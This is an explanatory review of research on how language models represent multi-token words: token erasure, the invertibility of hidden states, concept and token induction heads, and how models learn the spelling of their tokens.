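| Second token | Token just before the word | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| First token | Token just before the word | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| First token | Token two places before the word | 0.05 | −0.05 |

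The score is (0.7 + 0.6 − 0.15) / 5 = 0.23.

The negative weights keep the method from picking parts of words. Llama 2 splits "Calgary" into _Cal, g and ary. If the state at g loses information about _Cal, the loss lowers the score of the candidate "gary", because _Cal is outside it.

Because of the weights, the two inside terms can contribute at most 0.4 to the score of a two-token word. Yet "storm", which has two tokens, is one of the highest-scoring sequences for Llama 2, with an average score of 0.716. Under the formula, a score that high requires the preceding tokens to have become much easier to read between layers 1 and 9. A high score therefore need not come mainly from erasure inside the word.

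### Listing a model's implicit vocabulary

To extract a list of units, Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence in a document, then repeatedly took the highest-scoring one that didn't overlap with those already chosen, until the whole document was divided up. In a passage about Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences for Llama 2 included "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555), while fragments such as "together," with its comma scored much lower (0.028). They repeated this for 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token sequences that the method had picked more than once.

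For Llama 2, this gave 1,808 sequences, of which 44.9 percent (roughly 810) were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3, it gave 892 sequences, of which only about 5 percent (roughly 45) were multi-token words or names. On text from the Pile, the shares were lower, at about 30 percent for Llama 2 and 3 percent for Llama 3.

Recall was very low for both models. The Llama 2 list contained about 1.6 percent of the multi-token words in the articles, and the Llama 3 list about 0.1 percent. This is partly because a word that occurs only once can't get on the list. Even so, the method misses too many words to serve as an inventory of those a model knows.

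Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to vocabulary size. Llama 3's larger vocabulary already has single tokens for more of the ordinary words, so its implicit vocabulary may consist of longer expressions. The Llama 3 list does contain "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", but it also contains "an unincorpor" and "order of the NK", which are not meaningful units.

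Vocabulary size probably explains some of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. Llama 3 still splits many words, and the probes show the same collapse at their last tokens. In the Patchscopes experiments by Kaplan's group, Llama 3 also wrote out more multi-token words from a single state than Llama 2 did. If Llama 3 assembles these words and its probes show erasure, a working method should find many of them, even if it also finds longer phrases.

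The probes may be part of the problem. A sample of 428,000 training tokens averages about 13 examples per vocabulary entry for Llama 2 but only about 3 for Llama 3, and most of those are of common tokens. Poorly trained probes would give noisy probabilities and scores. Feucht and colleagues also compared several final layers for Llama 2 and found that layer 9 gave the best recall, but they report no such comparison for Llama 3. They acknowledge that without a reference list of what a model treats as a unit, nobody can tell a real item from an error of the method.

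### Three things "erased" could mean

The probe results are compatible with quite different accounts of what happens to the tokens. "Erased" could mean any of the following:

- The information is absent, so that no method could recover the tokens from the state.
- The information is present but not linearly readable.
- The information is present, but later layers do not use it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave a formal account of the difference between absent and unreadable information. Their measure depends on the observer as well as the data. For a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear ones, the usable information that a state Z carries about a token Y is

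I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V is the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family, first without the state and then with it. Suppose one number in the state is strongly positive or strongly negative whenever a certain token is present, and close to zero otherwise. Its absolute value shows whether the token is present, but a linear rule on that number has only one threshold, so it can't separate both extremes from the middle. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information in total and still offer little to a linear predictor.

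Computation can also increase usable information in this sense, and presumably reduce it. A model's layers could therefore make a token unreadable to a linear probe without destroying the information about it. The probes show that tokens become much harder to read linearly, but they can't show that the information is gone.

### Different texts almost never share a hidden state

The strongest evidence that the original tokens are not erased is a mathematical proof. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives every input its own hidden state at the last token.

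Take two different token sequences, s and s′, and let θ stand for all the parameters of the model. The squared distance between the two last-token states is

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The inputs collide when D(θ) = 0. The proof treats D as a function of the parameters and goes as follows:

1. All the operations in the model are real-analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes them around every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A polynomial in one variable, for example, has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them.
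2. D is not zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters separates the two inputs. If they differ in the last token, it is enough to switch off the rest of the network, so that the state is just that token's embedding plus its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first mismatch to the last position.
3. The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of inputs. Their collision sets together still have no volume, and a random starting point for training almost surely misses them all.
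4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it can't move a set with volume into a set without volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

The conditions are fairly mild. The model must read from left to right and use smooth activation functions, as did all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 2 and Llama 3. Training must start from random parameters and use gradient descent with step sizes below 1. Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing.

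von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, worked out the result layer by layer and extended it to other smooth training methods, such as the widely used optimizer Adam. But common practices such as clipping large gradients and training at low precision fall outside the proof. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. For an actual model, the absence of collisions is something to check.

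#### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 0.000001, and found none in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. For a harder test with GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma 3 model, they took the ten texts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the results. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion pairs tested per model. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama 3.1 and Mistral were mostly code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

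Rounding a model's hidden states can produce collisions by removing the small differences between the states of two texts. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per number, 1,713 pairs of texts ended up with identical states, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, and a model with rounded weights can still compute its states at higher precision.

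These tests were not designed to detect erasure, since they vary the last token by adding every possible token to a text, while the information that may be lost by the end of a word is mostly about its earlier tokens. A closer test would compare the same word split in two different ways, in otherwise identical text. The theorem also covers this case, because it applies to every token sequence, not just canonical ones. Busigin and Pinter's measurements are consistent with the theorem, as even their successful splits produced states that were close to the intact word's but not the same.

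Injectivity is also a weak property. A cryptographic hash gives practically every text its own code, but nobody can read the text from the code. Similarly, even if a state still identifies the tokens, the model may be unable to use them.

### Rebuilding the text from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact input. It requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of any one layer. SIPIT starts at the first position, where the state depends only on the first token. It runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed state, then fixes that token and moves to the second position, where again only one token is unknown.

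This takes at most T × |V| trials for T positions and a vocabulary of size |V|, but far fewer in practice because SIPIT uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. For Llama 3.1 8B, it tried about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary per token. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. For longer prompts, the running time rose only slightly with the depth of the layer.

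This is compatible with token erasure, because SIPIT never has to recover earlier tokens from the state at a word's last token, which is what the probes failed to do. For "northeastern", it identifies "ort" from the state at "ort", when the word is still incomplete and nothing has been erased. By the time it reaches "astern", it already has "_n", "ort" and "he", and only has to find the token that reproduces the observed state. This shows that the last state still distinguishes the current token, given the earlier ones and a copy of the model. The theorem implies that "ort" could in principle also be recovered from the state at "astern", but SIPIT doesn't do this, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

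*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a study of gradient-based inversion, has the same limit. It used last-layer states from GPT-2 Small, again at every position. The method adjusts an artificial embedding until the model's output matches the observed state, then looks for real tokens nearby. It recovered 66.9 percent of 10-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5 percent with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts and was much faster.

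The errors in this study occurred mostly at the most common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, while names, technical terms and digits were recovered almost without error. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of common function words lie close together, so a small inaccuracy is enough to select the wrong one. A wider search found most of the missed tokens, so the information was still in the states. A linear probe's failure to recover tokens is likewise poor evidence that they are missing.

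Deeper layers don't erase the text either. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states, but that method also needs the states of all the tokens.

### What a single state still contains

A method can show what one position retains only if it works from that position alone. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained a small nonlinear network to convert a last-token state into artificial embeddings, which a second language model then turned back into text. The training data were 640,000 Wikipedia passages.

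This recovered about half of the tokens in 16-token passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, recovery was best around layers 10 to 15, well past the depth at which the accuracy of the linear probes drops sharply. As passages got longer, recovery of the wording declined faster than recovery of the topic. An overlap score for individual words, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. Because a language model can write plausible Wikipedia prose without being given the state, Zhao and colleagues also trained the system on mismatched pairs of states and texts. Performance collapsed, so most of what the system recovers must come from the state.

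| Method | States it receives | What it recovers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | One position, any layer | Little about the tokens of a finished word |
| Nonlinear decoder | Last position, one layer | About half of a 16-token passage |
| Gradient-based inversion | Every position, last layer | Up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts |
| SIPIT | Every position, any one layer | The exact text |

Zhao and colleagues cut their passages at random places and didn't look at the ends of words separately. The best evidence on word endings comes from the Patchscopes experiments described earlier, in which Llama 2 wrote out most multi-token words from the last-token state alone. Writing out "northeastern" requires producing the right tokens in order, so for most of these words, the last-token state still contains the token information in some form at layers where linear probes do badly.

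That form may be the identity of the word. The tokenizer is a fixed procedure, so a state that identifies the word "northeastern" also determines its tokens, _n, ort, he and astern, as long as the text arrived in its canonical tokenization. But the connection is arbitrary, since thousands of unrelated words contain a given token and nothing about their meanings would place them all on one side of a linear boundary. If early layers replace a list of tokens with a representation of the word, linear probes should fail where Feucht and colleagues found they do. On this account, the model re-encodes the tokens, and only the old encoding is erased.

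### Do later layers use the tokens?

Whether later layers use the information is a separate question that requires an intervention to answer. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the information from the hidden states and checking whether the model's behavior changes. The procedure fits a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe relies on, and repeats until no linear probe can recover the information.

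At the end of a word, this method can identify almost nothing to delete. As Barez and colleagues point out, it assumes that a probe can decode the property. If the tokens remain only in a nonlinear form, deleting linear directions won't remove them.

One of the collision tests shows how a state can contain information with little bearing on what comes next. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different 50-token passages and added the same ending to each, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The model's next token was always "dog", but the states at "lazy" remained clearly different. These differences came from the earlier text and did not affect the model's first choice, though they may have affected the probabilities of other tokens.

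The model as a whole uses the original tokens. Some attention heads copy tokens verbatim, and when *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) disabled the strongest of them, most of the models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated. Researchers have also recovered a word's letters from later layers. But copying doesn't require the state at the word's last token to preserve the original tokens. The causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the states at _n, ort and he, and a later head can read each token from its own position.

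It is still unclear whether later layers use any trace of the individual tokens in the last token's state. One test would be to take a word that the model recognizes when it is split into tokens in two different ways, swap the two last-token states, and check whether the model's output changes on tasks that depend on the wording but not the meaning. None of these studies ran this experiment.

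## Does the model handle a word's meaning separately from its wording?

When a word appears again in a text, the model could copy either the whole word from the position of its last token or each token from its own position. Researchers have found attention heads that do each. Removing one set of heads damages different abilities than removing the other.

### Copying one token at a time

An induction head is an attention head that continues a sequence the model has already received. Given a text of the form A, B, …, A, it predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two attention layers. In the first, a head copies information about A into the next position, so the state at B records that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. A single layer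 could not do this, because B and the second A initially share no information.

Suppose a text contains the bird name "waxwing" as the tokens w, ax and wing. When w occurs again, an induction head promotes ax, and after ax it promotes wing. The head works just as well on nonsense, since it only matches tokens. But it doesn't help with translation, because a word and its translation usually have different tokens, and often a different number of them.

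In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues found a second set of induction heads, which copy whole words. They call these concept induction heads and the previously known kind token induction heads. The dual-route model is named after a theory of reading in psychology, in which one route converts letters into sounds and another leads directly to meaning. Some people with brain injuries seem to have lost the first route but kept the second. One patient read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school".

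### Telling the heads apart by the second token

Both kinds of head help to repeat "waxwing", so watching the model repeat it can't separate them. Feucht, Todd and colleagues used activation patching instead:

1. The clean prompt consists of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens followed by w.
2. The corrupted prompt has different random tokens before the line break. "Waxwing" no longer appears there, so the model has little reason to expect ax after w.
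3. They copy the output of one head from the clean run into the corrupted run, at the last random token, just before w.
4. They measure the probability of ax one position later, after w.

A head that copies only the next token would carry w into the corrupted run, and the prompt supplies w anyway. To make ax more likely, the head must carry something about the rest of the word. With c₂ for a word's second token, the score is

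concept copying = average of [P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted)]

The average covers 1,024 names and other subjects from a dataset of facts. The procedure for token heads was the same, except that it used random tokens in place of the word and measured the probability of the next token.

These effects are tiny. The top concept head in Llama 2 7B raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and the second-ranked head had about a tenth of that effect. The scores are therefore useful mainly for ranking heads, and few heads ranked high on both. Still, heads had at most a third as much effect on the second of two random tokens as on the second token of a name, which suggests that the top concept heads carry meaningful units rather than arbitrary lists of tokens.

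Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 is about to repeat "windowpane" (window, p, ane), its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while its concept heads attend to "ane", the last token, where a representation of the whole word should be available. Some heads do a little of both.

### Removing each kind of head

Scores this small are weak evidence of what the heads do, so Feucht, Todd and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads, replacing each one's output with its average over ordinary text, and tested what the model could still do. The model received a list of ten words and had to complete a parallel list, for example of English translations, antonyms or exact copies. The table summarizes the results for Llama 2 7B.

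| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Changing to capitals | Little change | Little change |

Each removal damages the tasks that the other leaves intact. This is much better evidence for two mechanisms than damage from only one removal would be, because the affected tasks might then simply have been harder. The model can still copy English words after each removal, presumably because either mechanism is enough.

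The separation is less clear in the other three models. In all four, removing concept heads hurt tasks that depend on meaning much more than those that depend on form. But Llama 3 8B seems to use both kinds of head to change words to capitals, and in OLMo 2 7B, an open research model, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token heads also hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht, Todd and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suggest that the two routes may not yet be fully separate in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

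The split between the two kinds of head is also less clear for single-token words. Removing concept heads harmed Llama 2's translation of single-token French words less than its translation of words with two or three tokens. This makes sense because the next token is then also the end of the word, so either kind of head can get the whole word by attending to that position.

#### Paraphrase instead of copying

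To find out what the concept route does alone, Feucht, Todd and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama 2 and prompted it to repeat an ornate sentence. The model kept the sense but changed the wording, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" into "many times", and dropping "not without pleasure". When they ran a similar test on Llama 3 with a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, the model wrote different code with the same effect.

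These are individual examples, not measured rates, and removing too many heads stops the copying altogether. The results also varied by model. Only Llama 3's rewritten code was correct, and Pythia's paraphrases were poor. With the same number of heads removed, OLMo 2 failed to copy a plain list of English words.

#### Later evidence for two routes

Some of OLMo 2's concept heads scored high on token copying earlier in training, so concept heads might develop out of token heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model with less incentive to copy. The training objective excluded every token that completes a pair already in the text. These made up 31.7 percent of all tokens. The model was 66 percent less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained one, and only one of its heads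 ever showed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 of 128 in the normal model. Yet the two models' concept-head scores hardly differed. Concept heads evidently don't need strong token heads to develop, though the training did not eliminate token copying.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the two routes in a different task. Their prompts call a technician "he" and a customer "she", and the model has to choose the right pronoun when the technician comes up again. It can retrieve the pronoun that goes with "technician" or copy the most recent one. In OLMo 2 7B, removing 11 concept heads, which do the retrieving, lowered accuracy from 80 to 16 percent, while removing 11 random heads had no effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing a single copying head raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent, so the routes can compete.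 In Llama 3.1 8B, however, removing the supposed concept heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

This supports a distinction between copying by association and copying by form, but it is only weak evidence for the claim about words. The pronouns were all single tokens, the "concept" was a link between a person and a pronoun, and each test used 50 examples.

### Do concept heads carry the same content in every language?

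If concept heads carry meaning, what they copy from a Spanish word should also be usable in a Chinese sentence. The test for this comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 one prompt that translates "book" from German to Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French to Chinese. Then they copied the full hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

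- Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

The model had apparently determined the output language before the concept, and the patch could change one without the other. Dumas and colleagues also replaced a concept's representation with its average over several languages, and translation improved. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been an unusable mixture.

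Feucht, Todd and colleagues applied the same design to the outputs of concept heads alone, copying them from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so copying the outputs had changed the meaning of the answer without changing its language. The effect was strongest when they used the top 80 heads.

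Another group, called function vector heads, carries information about which task to perform. When their outputs were copied from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. The separation is imperfect. Copying function vector heads did not switch the output from Chinese to Italian in the other pair of prompts, and in both Llama models the top concept head is also the top function vector head.

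#### The lean towards English

Even if later layers can express a vector in Chinese or Italian, the vector may not be neutral between languages. The patching test would give the same result if the vector were close to the English word and the later layers translated it. Averaging over languages doesn't rule this out either, because it removes differences between the versions but not a bias they share.

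There is considerable evidence that models represent meaning in a form biased towards English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) used the logit lens and found that the middle layers of Llama 2 were closer to the English version of the next word than to the correct, non-English one. It described the model as working internally with concepts biased towards English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) studied longer passages in four models. For Mandarin text, the English equivalent appeared in the middle layers for 41 percent of words in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages, and for 71 percent in Gemma 2. Across the languages tested, this happened mostly with nouns and verbs.

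Part of this may come from the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the lens with a probe that measures how closely a hidden state resembles those typical of each language. On the same states, the lens gave considerably more weight to English than the probe did, especially in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

But Schut and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on the lens. They computed vectors for topics such as animals from sentences in one language, then added them to the hidden states while the model wrote in another. Vectors from English generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. If concepts were language-neutral, the source language should have made little difference.

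The bias toward English probably reflects the training text. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found English-like middle layers in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse but not in mGPT, a smaller model whose training text had no dominant language. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that learning a second language changes how a model represents English concepts. The change was larger than the differences between separate training runs on English alone. Concept heads therefore carry content that works across languages but is partly shaped by the languages in the training text.

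### Arithmetic with meanings and with forms

Older systems that gave each word a single vector became known for solving analogies by arithmetic, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. They suspected that the arithmetic works poorly there because hidden states also contain much information unrelated to meaning, such as spelling and grammatical form.

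The product of a head's value matrix V and its output matrix O picks out the information that the head normally copies. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 top concept heads to get a single matrix, which they call a concept lens:

L = Σ O V

To test an analogy, they ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", took the state at its last token and multiplied it by L. They then computed

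L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether the nearest word was Beijing. With the concept lens, such analogies succeeded 80 percent of the time, against 47 percent with raw hidden states. Because L is linear, this sum equals L·(Athens − Greece + China). The lens thus leaves the arithmetic unchanged and affects only the search for the nearest word, where it gives more weight to the differences that concept heads copy.

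The same construction with token heads works better for changes of form, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns work with either lens. Plural verb forms such as "searches" work only with the token lens, possibly because they reflect grammatical agreement more than meaning.

The arithmetic fails for many other relations. Sometimes the word nearest the result is one of the words that went into the sum. Opposites can't work even in principle, because possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens did better than a matrix built from all the model's heads.

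Neither lens strictly isolates a smaller space, although the paper's title refers to "subspaces", because each sum of 80 heads uses all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. Accuracy held up when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions of each lens, so a small part of the space is enough. But high accuracy on different tasks doesn't establish that the two sets of directions are separate, and plural nouns worked with both lenses, which suggests some overlap. These results also come from one model.

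### What depends on the tokenizer

The four models in the removal experiments have different tokenizers, and all of them have heads that matter more for meaning than for form, so the division is not specific to one vocabulary. The experiments don't show whether the meaning route would be the same under another tokenizer, because the models also differ in training text and none of the tests compares what the concept heads of two models carry.

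The tokenizer also affects the measurements. The concept copying score needs a second token, so "waxwing" qualifies only because the tokenizer splits it. A larger vocabulary might contain it whole, which would exclude it from the test and put it among the single-token words, where the two routes overlap. The lean towards English may also depend on the tokenizer. *Do Llamas Work in English?* found a weaker detour through English where the other language had its own tokens. The logit lens can return only single tokens, so this difference could come from the model's concepts or from the method used to measure them.

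A direct test would be to train two models on the same text with different tokenizers, fit a map between their hidden states, and check whether the output of one model's concept heads, after mapping, still produces the right word in the other model.

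## What does a model know about the spelling of its tokens, and how did it learn it?

A model receives "cat" as a number, which contains no information about the letters c, a and t. If developers shuffled the numbers before training, the model would learn just as well. Models can still learn to spell. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) found that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, spelled more than 99 percent of English words correctly after 20 examples. They called this the "spelling miracle". T5-XXL, with 11 billion parameters, spelled only 66 percent of the most common words correctly, even after extra training on spelling.

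Ordinary text gives a model little direct information about how its tokens are spelled. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) points out that people almost never write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. It concludes that a word's context carries almost no information about its letters. This can't be literally true, because context helps to predict the word, which determines the letters. But a model that receives only token numbers has no list connecting words with letters, so it must mostly infer the connection from which tokens occur near which others.

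### Letters in the embeddings

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell tokens letter by letter from their embeddings alone, then tested it on 1,000 other tokens. It spelled 32.9 percent of them correctly for GPT-2 Medium and 31.8 percent for RoBERTa-Large, a model trained to fill in missing words. It spelled none correctly with random vectors in place of the embeddings. Part of the success came from near-duplicates, since a network that has learned to spell "dog" can guess "dogs". When they removed similar tokens and other forms of the same word from the training data, the scores fell to 16.5 and 17.7 percent.

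Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one probe per letter, using equal numbers of tokens with and without that letter, so guessing scores about 50 percent. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they report an average score of 93.7. That is too high for an average, because the same paper gives scores of only 83 to 86 for the vowels A, E, O and U. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, noticed that 93.7 matches only the result for z. When they repeated the measurement, GPT-J scored 88.0 percent.

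Even this figure is inflated by differences in token length. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an e than a three-letter one, and embeddings carry information about length, so a probe can do fairly well from length alone. Sato and Sasano therefore matched the lengths of the tokens with and without each letter. Accuracy fell to 84.0 percent for GPT-J and from 79.4 to 75.5 percent for GPT-2, still far above chance.

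### How merge order gives letters away

To find out where this knowledge comes from, Sato and Sasano trained small 12-layer models on web text and on altered versions of it. In one version, they independently replaced every letter with a random one, so that "she dreams she is dreaming" became "xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjsrumez". In another, they replaced each vocabulary item with its own random string throughout the text, which preserves grammar but breaks any link between a word's letters and its use. They trained models on each version with BPE tokens and with whole words as tokens, then probed the embeddings for information about letters.

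| Tokens | Original text | Permanent substitutes | Random letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPE | 66.7% | 53.8% | 58.2% |
| Whole words | 61.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Either alteration reduced the probes' accuracy to chance when the tokens were whole words. With BPE tokens, the probes still reached 58.2 percent on random letters, which have no meaning, grammar or English spelling to learn from, so the remaining information must come from the tokenizer.

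It comes from the order of the merges. Suppose the random text contains the word "abcd", and the tokenizer has already joined the preceding space to a. The next step depends on which pair comes earlier in its list of merges:

| Earlier merge | Steps | Resulting tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b + c | _a b c d → _a bc d → _a bcd | _a, bcd |
| c + d | _a b c d → _a b cd → _ab cd | _ab, cd |

If a tokenizer merges the letters b and c early, a token ending in b will rarely come just before a token starting with c, because the tokenizer will usually have joined the two letters. This applies to every token that ends in b, so a model trained to predict the next token learns that these tokens have similar successors and gives them similar embeddings. A probe can detect this similarity, even though the model never receives the b in them as a separate letter.

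Sato and Sasano tested this with a tokenizer whose vocabulary contained every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space. The probes reached 62.4 percent accuracy on random letters. When they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which destroyed the pattern of neighboring tokens, accuracy fell to 50.1 percent.

The results by position are also consistent with a leak across token boundaries. In tokens at the start of a word, the probes detected the third letter, which touches the next token, with 90.6 percent accuracy, but detected the first letter, which follows a space, only at chance. In tokens later in the word, they detected the two outer letters with 73.8 and 72.5 percent accuracy and the middle letter with 61.2 percent.

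Models may also learn about letters because tokenizers split related forms of a word differently. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole after a space but splits it into "d" and "ictionary" elsewhere, and it splits "dictionaries" after a space into "diction" and "aries". Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that learning which letters these tokens share helps a model connect them. They tested the idea with simple word vectors, trained on text in which they split some words at random. The letter probes' score rose from 63.2 to 66.0 when they split 5 percent of words, but fell to 62.3 at 50 percent, possibly because each token then occurred too rarely. The gain is small, and they did not repeat the test with a transformer.

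### What English gives away

English spelling patterns also give clues to a token's letters. To separate these clues from those in merge order, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer that cuts words every three letters, so "enterprise" becomes ent, erp, ris and e. They trained a model with this tokenizer on ordinary web text and compared it with a BPE model, using only tokens of up to three letters.

| Tokenizer | First token of a word | Later tokens |
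| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-letter cuts | 50.1% | 80.3% |
| BPE | 75.3% | 86.2% |

One proposed explanation is that the letters already written limit which ones can follow. For example, "tch" usually comes after a short vowel, as in "catch". A later token in a word therefore relates predictably to the token before it, while the first token has no earlier part of the word to relate to.

This explains the 80.3 percent score better than the 50.1 percent score. Spelling patterns work in both directions, so the tokens after "ent" should give some information about its last letter. In the random-letter experiment, the letter next to the following token was the easiest to detect. Many three-letter tokens at the start of a word are also complete words, such as "cat", and whole-word tokens scored 61.2 percent on the original text. Sato and Sasano don't explain why the first token still scores no better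 than chance.

Grammar contributes less. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12 percent of English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that gives adverbs similar embeddings has also grouped many words with a y. When Sato and Sasano removed endings such as the plural -s from the training text, accuracy fell 3.0 points from the 61.2 percent baseline. When they also removed endings such as -ly and -ful, the total drop was 3.9 points.

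They also looked for links between sound and meaning, as in "slip", "slide" and "slope". For each target letter, they split the probe's data so that the letter next to it was never the same in training and testing. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points when they split by the preceding letter and 3.4 points when they split by the following one. But the split also separates the "ly" of adverbs and the "ed" of past tenses, so grammatical endings probably account for part of this loss too.

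None of this explains why larger models know so much more about spelling. Sato and Sasano's model reached 66.7 percent, well below GPT-J's 84.0 percent. The two researchers couldn't rule out that models also learn from word lists and explicit spelling rules in their training text.

Cosma and colleagues trained small models to edit sequences of made-up words, for instance by reversing them or deleting a letter. The models could learn a word's letters only from examples where those letters appeared as separate tokens. The words were random strings in random order, so neither English nor merge order provided clues to their spelling. The models acquired this skill suddenly and late in training, and larger vocabularies delayed it further. Sato and Sasano's probes, by contrast, improved gradually, from 61.4 percent at their first checkpoint. Large models may therefore pick up rough statistical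 clues early and learn exact spellings later, though neither experiment followed both in the same model.

### The layer where spelling appears

*Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) studies how four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters spell single tokens of at least five letters. Given three examples, Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 percent of its tokens correctly, while Amber, an open model with a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9 percent correctly.

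They then trained a separate probe for each of the first five letter positions, using only the embeddings. For Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, the probes predicted the first letter of unseen tokens with more than 80 percent accuracy but were steadily less accurate on later letters. For Amber, the probes were much less accurate even on the first letter. The models could spell far more than these probes recovered from their embeddings.

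Hiraoka and Inui looked for the layers where the missing letters appear as a model spells a word. After a model has written "t o" for "token", it must predict k from the position of o. They trained probes to predict the next letter from the hidden state at that position in each layer. Accuracy rose in the early layers, dropped in the middle and then climbed again until it was almost perfect near the end. Hiraoka and Inui call the layer with the sharpest later rise the breakthrough. In Llama 3, it comes about 45 percent of the way through the network. Amber also had a later rise, but a weaker one.

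The letters may be available at the target token's own position well before the breakthrough, and attention heads may then copy them to the position where the next letter is due. The probe reads only this later position, and in three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer where attention to the target token peaked. Any model that spells well will also show the final peak, because its last state has to predict the next letter.

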